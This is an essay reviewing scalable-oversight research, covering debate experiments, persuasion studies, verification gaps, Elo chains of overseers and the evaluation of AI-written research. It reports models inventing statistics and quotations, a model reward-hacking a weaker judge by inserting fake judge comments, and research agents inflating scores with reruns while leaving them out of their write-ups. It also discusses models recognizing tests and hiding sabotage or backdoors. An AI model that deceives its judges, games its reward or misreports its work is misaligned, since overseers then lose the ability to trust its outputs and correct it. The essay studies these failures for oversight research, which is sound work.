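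On the reading questions, the model had learned to invent statistics and quotations to support wrong answers, and to stop contradicting itself mid-argument. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead of predicted approval, it misled people far less often. But Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone made solutions unreadable, so removing the incentive to mislead does not by itself make a model's work easy to check.

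### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike with a story they have never seen, judges often already have opinions on real questions. Irving and colleagues had worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited some judges who shared the scientific consensus and others who were sceptical of it, and analysed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser.

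Both groups were more accurate after debates than after talking to a single adviser, and the benefit was larger for judges who shared the consensus. When these judges started with a wrong answer and kept it, their confidence rose by 20.0% after a single adviser and by 9.9% after a debate. A supervisor who becomes more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

This was the third experiment in which human judges did better with a debate than with one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) gives weaker support. Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes these never existed will tend to think that US policy in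 the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short rounds.

The study had 507 participants, each of whom took part in only one session. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. They chose one of the two statements and gave their confidence, read a debate or a conversation with a single adviser, and then answered again. The participants were non-experts facing a model that knew the subject and argued well. This is closer to how people use AI than a setup that hides a text from the judge, but their disadvantage was still mostly a lack of factual knowledge.

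Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Judges with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and the adviser made them more confident but not more accurate. The gain from debate is statistically significant but probably smaller than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. If its members had guessed again at random, their expected score would have risen by almost nine points. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after it, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

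Two other groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them. Reading raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant by itself. If we infer the head counts from the percentages and pool all three groups, 48% of 324 people were right before reading and 59% afterwards. People would rarely do that well by guessing. The pooled gain of about ten points is a better estimate than the 16 points in the main comparison. Judges were still wrong about four times in ten after reading, much more often than in the experiments with hidden stories, where debaters could prove what the text said.

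Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something general. Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, which is not a significant gain. The plausible range for the second figure is 49% to 67%, so people may have transferred a useful amount of knowledge or none.

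Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion between people barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. The votes reuse answers already counted above, so they are not additional evidence that debate works.

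Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did, and a good argument for the wrong side could hurt their accuracy more. In panels of identical models, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds.

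Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having specialists check them, so the statements may contain errors. The tasks were also simple choices between two facts. Nobody had to follow a long chain of reasoning, which is where an obfuscated argument would mislead people.

### Persuaded, or unable to check

Some of the largest experiments on people's reactions to AI arguments study persuasion rather than oversight. One of them, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025), measured how far nearly 77,000 people in Britain changed their opinions after each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a bigger model or tailoring the message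 to the person mattered less.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. This correlation does not prove that false claims persuade better than true ones, because the persuasive models used many facts and figures, and a model that produces more of these may get more of them wrong. The result still supports Wen and colleagues on a much larger scale, because in both cases training a model to convince people made its output less trustworthy than it seemed.

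The models in the *Science* experiments had no opponent, so the fair comparison is with Khan and colleagues' single adviser, not their debaters. In both cases more persuasion meant less accuracy, whereas Khan and colleagues' more persuasive debaters led judges toward the truth.

Another reason political opinions are a poor guide to verification is that a person who changes their mind about a tax has not necessarily made a mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with definite answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Across four experiments, about a thousand people answered 30 such questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those again. The adviser, usually an AI, had instructions to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

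In the third experiment, the AI used the last conversation to argue against the correct answer that the participant had given with the most confidence, 95% on average. If the AI had been wrong in all four earlier conversations and participants had seen the correct answer after each one, it changed their minds 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it changed their minds 48% of the time. An AI that had always been right changed their minds 38% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference from 48%. Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust an AI that had misled them every time.

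These results are alarming, but they do not show that people were unable to verify the answers. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, although participants were allowed five. Participants could not look anything up, and no second adviser pointed out the error. Many would probably have recognized it if someone had shown it to them, as laypeople did with the tricks in deceptive programs.

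A person is persuaded when they change their mind, but they are unable to verify a claim only if they still cannot tell whether it is true after a serious attempt, with time, suitable tools and a critic who points to the alleged flaw. A person can be persuaded of a false answer that they could have refuted in ten minutes, and a careful referee can refuse to accept a proof because it is too hard to check. The time limits in most of these experiments make the two hard to distinguish. For example, many people cannot check a page of arithmetic in forty-five seconds, even though humans can verify arithmetic when they have enough time.

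Persuasion still matters to oversight, because developers train models on the verdicts people actually give, not on those they could give with more effort. Those verdicts are informative to the extent that people accept true claims more often than false ones. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, during the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the AI changed people's minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If a developer initially thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right, learning that the AI has talked someone into it should raise that probability only to about 60%. On questions about which participants were very unsure, the AI was as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for the truth, so their agreement was no evidence that an answer was right.

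Human advisers in the fourth experiment were less convincing than GPT-5, especially when they lied. They succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant. If it is real, habits of judgment that work tolerably well on people may work less well on AI.

To measure whether judges are unable to verify an objection, an experimenter would have to give them true objections in some cases and equally polished false ones in others, allow days instead of minutes, and record how long they took to reach a stable verdict. The debates about stories hidden from the judge come closest to this. They show that people can usually recognize a correct objection when it rests on a fact they can check directly, but not whether they can do so when it rests on a reasoning step they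 find hard.

Feedback also protects people less than the third experiment suggests. It teaches them how reliable an adviser has been, but an adviser can use a good record to mislead them. In the first experiment, some participants saw the AI give correct answers in four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it argued for a wrong answer to a question they were unsure about, and 96% of them accepted that answer.

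## Experiments with weak AI models judging stronger ones

Experiments with human judges are slow and usually small, but researchers can run many thousands of debates if a weaker AI model replaces the human judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, had a model write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Generating the arguments cost about $500 per question, but a small open model could judge all 50,000 exchanges for about $3.

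Researchers can also choose how much weaker the judge is, which is hard to do with people. Most usefully, they can train the stronger model on the judge's verdicts and see what it learns. This takes so many verdicts that it would cost too much with human judges. But a weak model may not make the same mistakes as a person. In the October 2026 comparison by Carro and colleagues, reading debates made people more accurate but made one small model much less accurate.

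### Measuring the gap in models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a formula. A generator *f* answers many questions, a verifier *g* scores the answers, and a filter keeps the answers that score well. If *J* is the share of answers that are right, then

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* after filtering by *g*) − *J*(*f*).

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the verifier accepts 50 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 65 accepted answers, 77% are right, so the gap is 17 percentage points. If the verifier accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however easy the answers were to check in principle. The formula therefore measures how useful one verifier is to one generator, and only indirectly how hard the two tasks are.

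In their experiments, the gap grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator did, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. When a weak model checked a stronger one, as an overseer would, the gap was not always positive. It also vanished in several other cases:

- Small models got nothing from checking their own answers to school mathematics problems, even though they solved some of the problems.
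- On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model in one family, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly.
- On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited. One of them went from 9% to 26% correct.
- When models repeatedly trained on the answers they had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

The sudoku result is the most surprising. The smaller models could not check solutions well enough to benefit, even though large sudoku puzzles are a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check.

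The trivia result depends on how often a model has seen a fact in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. The researchers then changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave only the new answer to open questions, but they confirmed both the old and new answers when asked to verify either one. A judge that confirms both answers could agree with both sides of a debate.

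### Checkers with the same blind spots

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same measure on 37 models and nine sets of tasks. Filtering helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the solver and the verifier came from different model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from their own family.

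One harmless part of the explanation is that newer reasoning models already check their work as they go, so a second check helps less. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases like "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. But checking also helped less as the answers of two different models became more alike, which suggests that similar models miss the same errors.

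Using many verifiers helps up to a point. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had one model write 100 answers to each question and combined 33 weak verifiers to pick the best. They define the gap differently, as the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 100, minus the share for which the verifiers picked a right one, so a larger gap means the verifiers missed right answers on more questions. At least one answer was right for 91.9% of the questions, though some of those were probably lucky guesses, since three of the four tests were multiple-choice. The most common answer was right 72.2% of the time, and the combined verifiers' pick was right 87.7% of the time, which reduced the gap from about 20 points to about four.

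Each extra verifier added less than the one before, partly because the verifiers had similar biases on hard questions. Shared errors are a particular danger for this method because it assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. With very few known answers, it estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how the verifiers' scores agree, so it would treat agreement on a misconception held by most of them as a sign of accuracy.

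### Debates before a weaker model

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates about programming tasks and visual puzzles. GPT-5-nano judged debates between instances of the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between instances of Qwen3-8B. Each debater defended its own solution, so both could be right or both wrong, and the judge could see the whole task. Debate made verdicts less accurate in 11 of 16 conditions, compared with having advisers defend their solutions without an opponent. It made no difference in four conditions and helped in one.

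The judge did worst when both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks, GPT-5-nano gave the right verdict in 11% of these cases after a debate, but in 62% when the two advisers did not respond to each other. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters addressing each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. Judges did as well or better when they saw the solutions without the arguments. Any improvement over solving the tasks themselves came from seeing a stronger model's answer.

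A simpler format worked better in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One copy of a model, the proposer, offered a solution, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone. The last column shows how much the judge's macro-F1 improved when the judge heard the critic as well as the proposer. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

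| Debater and judge | Tasks | Debater alone | Judge alone | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | +7 to +14, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | No clear effect |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | No clear effect |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14 |
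| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +16 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet it gained about as much from the critic as any other judge. This is good evidence for Christiano's view that confirming a flaw can be much easier than doing the work. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A critic can suggest a different rule or point to a square that breaks the pattern, and the judge can check either one without having found the rule on its own.

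All the models were better at judging solutions than at producing them, even in the two pairings where debate failed, so this gap did not predict when debate would help. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's claims. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, when it mostly summarized the arguments it was given.

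Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later summary in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds mathematics, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. If so, the minimum cannot simply be the share of tasks the judge can solve, because the two judges with the lowest solve rates benefited most.

Neither of these experiments trained the debaters, so neither could show whether a debater would learn to exploit the judge.

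### Training against the judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model's verdicts replace people's ratings, and reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in those verdicts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train.

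The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The stronger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or to a critic. It was doing this about 90% of the time less than a third of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

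In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded using the answer key, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the latter two. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy did not collapse after the peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

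The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They expect debate training to end this way unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by removing its space for reasoning, the critic made up quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply fixed much of this problem. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and co-authors, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

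One of their smaller experiments is directly relevant to Christiano's request to Wentworth. When the researchers used the answer key to train a critic, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent.

This is only partial evidence that the flaws were hard to confirm. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So even a judge who had confirmed the faulty step might still have had to solve the problem.

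It is unclear how much the critic's own training matters. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and favouring those the judge rated highest. On programming tasks, this made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic prevented the decline. Also favouring the most effective critiques made almost no difference. In the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no better results than having no critic. Arcadia's main results come from only 28 questions, and its selection was much weaker than in real training, so a solver may not have had enough opportunity to learn to beat an untrained critic.

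### A chain of overseers

The plan of using each trusted system to supervise a slightly stronger one creates a chain of overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such a chain would work. They treated each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it, and rated both with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

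*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill in the game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between overseers and their opponents. In debates, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

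In one example, the target system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in the game. For both the overseer and the target, each point of general ability adds one point of skill.

1. If the overseer faces the target directly, it wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(300/400)), or 15%.
2. Now add a system halfway between them. It is 250 points weaker than the target, so it leads the first overseer by only 50 points in the game. The overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(50/400)), or 43%.
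3. The middle system, now trusted, becomes the overseer. It plays that role 250 points better than the first overseer did, so the target leads it by 50 points too, and it also wins 43% of the time.
4. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain works with probability 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%.

With three steps, the overseer wins each step 55% of the time but all three only 16% of the time. Two steps are therefore best here, though only slightly better than one.

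Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to the four games they had tested, with a target 400 points above the first overseer and the best number of steps for each game. Oversight succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in a role-play about an AI trying to escape from a company. It succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

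These rates are rough extrapolations. The 14 models tested span only 274 points of general ability, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best systems. The models also deceived because a prompt told them to, and none had been trained to deceive. Winning one game is also an imperfect measure of the ability to supervise a model, since a developer will usually see thousands of its outputs.

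The arithmetic of chains is more dependable. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the whole chain has only a 60% chance. Raising that to 90% requires each step to succeed about 99% of the time, which in the Elo formula means the overseer must be about 800 points ahead in the game. Dividing a large gap into small steps helps when the game favours the overseer at equal general ability. When the game favours the other side, a single step is best, although it will probably fail.

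The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. If each system learns from the verdicts of the one before it, the kinds of error that the first overseer misses could go undetected at every later step.

### How far oversight extends human reach

Some alignment researchers think an oversight method is good to the extent that it produces more accurate verdicts for each hour of human time, and that asking whether oversight works is the wrong question. They expect that people could judge most of what the first powerful AI systems do if they spent long enough on each action, but that there will be far too many actions for this. When an AI agent fixes a bug, for example, a programmer can read the new code, the tests and the record of what the agent did, but nobody can spend a week on each of a thousand fixes.

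Suppose a company can pay for six minutes of an expert's time per fix. If a critic helps reviewers catch flaws in six minutes that would otherwise take an hour, they find those flaws ten times faster, even if they still miss ones that take a week to confirm. Speed can matter as well as cost, because an agent may have to wait for a verdict before continuing.

This way of thinking is especially useful for slightly superhuman systems. A dangerous action by such a system could plausibly pass a six-minute review, but it probably wouldn't pass one that used an AI project's whole budget. This approach also fits Christiano's suggestion to measure flaws by the hours people need to recognize them, and it makes partial successes like the 45% in the DeepMind experiment easier to interpret.

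The argument assumes that more effort leads to better verdicts. More effort doesn't improve the verdict in Wentworth's refrigerator example, where the buyer has no standard to judge by, or when the critic and the judge share a misconception.

Most of these experiments also use tasks whose answers a program can check. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no definite answer.

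In all the 2026 debate experiments by Elasky et al., and in the one at DeepMind, the judge came from the same developer as the model it judged, and the two probably shared much of their training data. Judges from another model family might do better if the pattern that Lu and colleagues found also holds for debates. People differ from AI models far more than two model families differ from each other, so human judges may catch errors that every model misses, and vice versa. But developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, and those judges would probably make many of the same errors as the models they judge.

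## Research and advice that have no answer key

People will want AI to interpret experiments, choose research directions, make forecasts and propose ways to keep later AI systems safe. No program can check most of this work, and often nobody knows the right answer. Reviewers have to judge it by reading it, asking questions and seeing what happens later.

### Leike's argument

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a recorded workshop talk, Leike called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His main example was a bug in a large program written by AI, which a reviewer can confirm much more easily than find. He added that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one.

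The sports example is weak because a match has rules and a score, which serve as an answer key. Leike made the same point about chess, where a judge can ignore the strategy and look at who won. The smartphone example is more like research, but Wentworth later used purchases of that kind to argue that buyers overlook most of a product's flaws.

The discussion also covered cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Leike accepted that there are exceptions but said the question is whether they include the tasks we care about. He claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is not an exception.

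Leike sorted tasks into levels, following the structure of recursive reward modelling. People can evaluate level-one tasks unaided, level-two tasks with an AI assistant that does only level-one tasks, and so on. Level two would give people all the alignment research that has no flaws they could confirm if someone pointed them out. He thought level two alone would get us very far.

A reviewer may need help to confirm a flaw. Leike said that if the only evidence of a bug is a complicated test case, the reviewer needs another assistant to look for mistakes in the test case.

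He acknowledged that people may not know which level a proposal is on, which is the main difficulty. Training that rewards convincing proposals may produce proposals with a fundamental flaw that nobody can recognize. A model might also be better than its overseers at identifying which tasks they can check, and behave well only on those.

Leike's last argument was that people would be in trouble anyway if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce. A researcher with a good idea could not convince anyone else, and the field would have to wait for everyone to reach it independently. This is a good reason to think evaluation is usually easier among colleagues trying to help each other, but it doesn't show that evaluation is reliable enough to catch a proposal optimized to convince.

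### Knowing what to ask

Wentworth thinks that in most fields expertise is no easier to recognize than to acquire, because the hard part is mostly knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. Someone who hires a programmer can check that the program runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand the code or modify it later, so they can't tell good work from work that will cause trouble in a year. He adds that clear examples are rare because quality in such fields is usually hard to make visible.

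Christiano gave the example of a mediocre theoretical computer scientist, who can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one. He thought the same was true of philosophy and alignment, particularly if authors have to justify their ideas convincingly, though he knew others had different intuitions.

Wentworth was thinking of a reviewer from outside the field, while Christiano had in mind a mediocre computer scientist who already knows which questions the field asks. The best human experts would probably compare to a slightly superhuman system as that mediocre computer scientist compares to the best one, which favours Christiano. But if the system's advantage came from asking questions that nobody in the field had considered, the experts would be outsiders too.

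AI critics could help outsiders by supplying the questions. The outsiders would then still have to decide which questions matter.

### A method that fails only after deployment

Suppose an AI proposes a training method that is meant to stop models from secretly sabotaging their developers' work, and reports 2,000 tests without any sabotage. A critic raises three objections:

- The training data included 300 of the test scenarios.
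- The model can tell a test from real work, so the results show only how it behaves when it recognizes a test.
- The method works only because the model is too weak to hide sabotage, and will fail on a stronger model.

Reviewers can confirm the overlap with the training data in minutes by comparing two lists, as Leike would expect. Finding out whether the model recognizes tests takes longer. Reviewers can make the tests more realistic and see whether sabotage appears. If it does, they have confirmed the objection, but if it doesn't, the model may have recognized the new tests as well.

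Nobody can confirm the objection about stronger models until a stronger model exists. Reviewers who always accepted it would reject every method, since a critic could raise it against any of them, but always ignoring it would leave them unprotected when it is true. At best, they can ask *why* the method should keep working and judge the explanation, which requires the kind of expertise Wentworth described.

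An outsider working alone would probably find 2,000 clean tests impressive. With the critic's help, they would know about the problem of test recognition, but they might give it no more weight than a complaint about the report's statistics.

### Two rejected papers

A recent experiment shows how much this weighting matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other was about building an alarm that detects when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who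 wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Some of the flaws were easy to confirm. The agent working on the alarm tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". In the personality paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait largely by counting words associated with it. A model could score as more cheerful just by using more cheerful words.

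Noticing other flaws required knowledge of the field. Nguyen recognized that the detection method the agent recommended was either the same as one earlier method or part of another. It was unclear which, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. A reviewer who did not know the earlier work might have thought the method was new.

Kirgis and colleagues write that such grading takes experts days, so they could study only two papers. The reviewers had also already spent months on the same questions.

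AI reviewers that had never seen the original papers found many of the same problems. One reviewer, given only the agent's finished paper and a review form, noticed that the personality traits were hand-picked and that six failed statistics did not justify a general conclusion. So an evaluator without the answer could have caught much of what was wrong, as Leike would have predicted.

But the AI reviewers mixed the most serious problems in with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all about equally. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to redesign their experiments. Their own reviewer mostly recommended a "weak reject", and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. This supports a weaker version of Wentworth's argument, in which a critic can raise the right questions but seeing which ones are decisive still takes expertise.

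The experiment also can't show that the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers gave favourable or borderline workshop ratings to five papers by agents that had chosen their own questions, but nobody had calibrated the ratings against human decisions.

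The human verdicts may also be wrong, because the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study's co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or were stuck on early conclusions.

Ordinary peer review is even less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a conference accepts 25 papers out of 100, a second committee would accept only 12 or 13 of those 25. A committee choosing at random would accept about six of them. The verdicts therefore contain some information, but one committee's approval is fairly weak evidence that an AI's paper is good.

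### Write-ups that left things out

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were fairly honest about their failures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which the models were less honest. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. It compared their results with those of a recent method designed by humans, which neither model had seen and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

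On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times the part of the technique that counted achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from luck. If chance moves a score up or down with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless technique will average about 1.5 points above its true level. Their transcripts show that both models recognized this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the scores. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the techniques in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on.

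Epoch's researchers found this out by checking each result and reading the transcripts, and most of that work did not require knowing the human method. Any competent evaluator could have noticed the reruns in the transcripts, but Sol's write-up gave no sign of them. Christiano made a related point in 2022 when he wrote that judging machine-learning research usually takes more data than a paper contains, such as the code or an independent replication.

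Knowing the human method was useful in two other ways. It showed how much improvement was possible, so nobody could mistake a small gain for the best available. It also revealed that the highest-scoring technique, from the newer model GPT-6 Astra, was based on a partial copy of the human method. The model did not mention that method, although its training data probably included the human paper. An evaluator who did not know the method might have credited the model with inventing it.

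Evaluators with full access to the evidence may still be unable to tell what it shows. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. Evaluators can confirm from a transcript that a model repeated a run, but no single record could show how much slower Anthropic's research would have been without AI.

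### Using people as the standard

When a task has no answer key, evaluators often judge the work by the standards of experienced staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch's regular work, such as planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two newer leading models, and found that none met the standard for employees.

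In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This approach works well as long as the staff are better than the models. A slightly superhuman system would sometimes be right when it disagreed with the staff, and the evaluation would record its correct answer as a mistake. If a model and an expert disagree about 20 philosophical arguments, the number of disagreements doesn't show whose judgment is better. Even answer keys need checking, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one popular programming benchmark are broken.

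### Partial substitutes for ground truth

Overseers can also wait for results. They could deploy models trained with the method against sabotage and watch what happens. But a method that fails in one deployment out of ten has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 deployments without a failure. Those deployments would probably involve weaker models than the ones people are most worried about, and the first failure could do serious harm. Nobody would learn anything about the methods that reviewers had rejected. Waiting also helps only if people keep checking. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

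Replication gives faster results. If a second team had trained models a few times with Fable 5's technique and reported every run, the apparent gain would have disappeared. But a second team that copied the personality experiment would have found the same increase in cheerful words. Replication shows whether a result was luck, but not whether the experiment measured the right thing. If a model recognizes one team's tests, it will probably recognize a copy of them.

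An overseer can also ask an AI for predictions that people can check soon, such as how often sabotage will appear in a new set of tests. These forecasts can expose overconfidence. Before Kirgis and colleagues shared any results, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them.

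Rare disasters are much harder to forecast reliably. Suppose an adviser says each of 20 plans has a 1% risk of going badly wrong, but the true risk is 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them will go wrong, in which case the adviser will look well calibrated. In strategy, people can usually check forecasts only for the plan they chose, because they never see how the alternatives would have turned out. An adviser can also earn trust on easy questions and exploit it on a hard one, as the AI did in one of the persuasion experiments.

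For planted errors, Leike recommended a randomized trial:

1. Take a real question and an AI's answer to it.
2. Have an AI insert a subtle flaw into a copy of the answer.
3. Show each evaluator either the original or the altered copy, with or without an AI assistant.
4. Measure how often the evaluators find the flaw, and whether the assistant helps.

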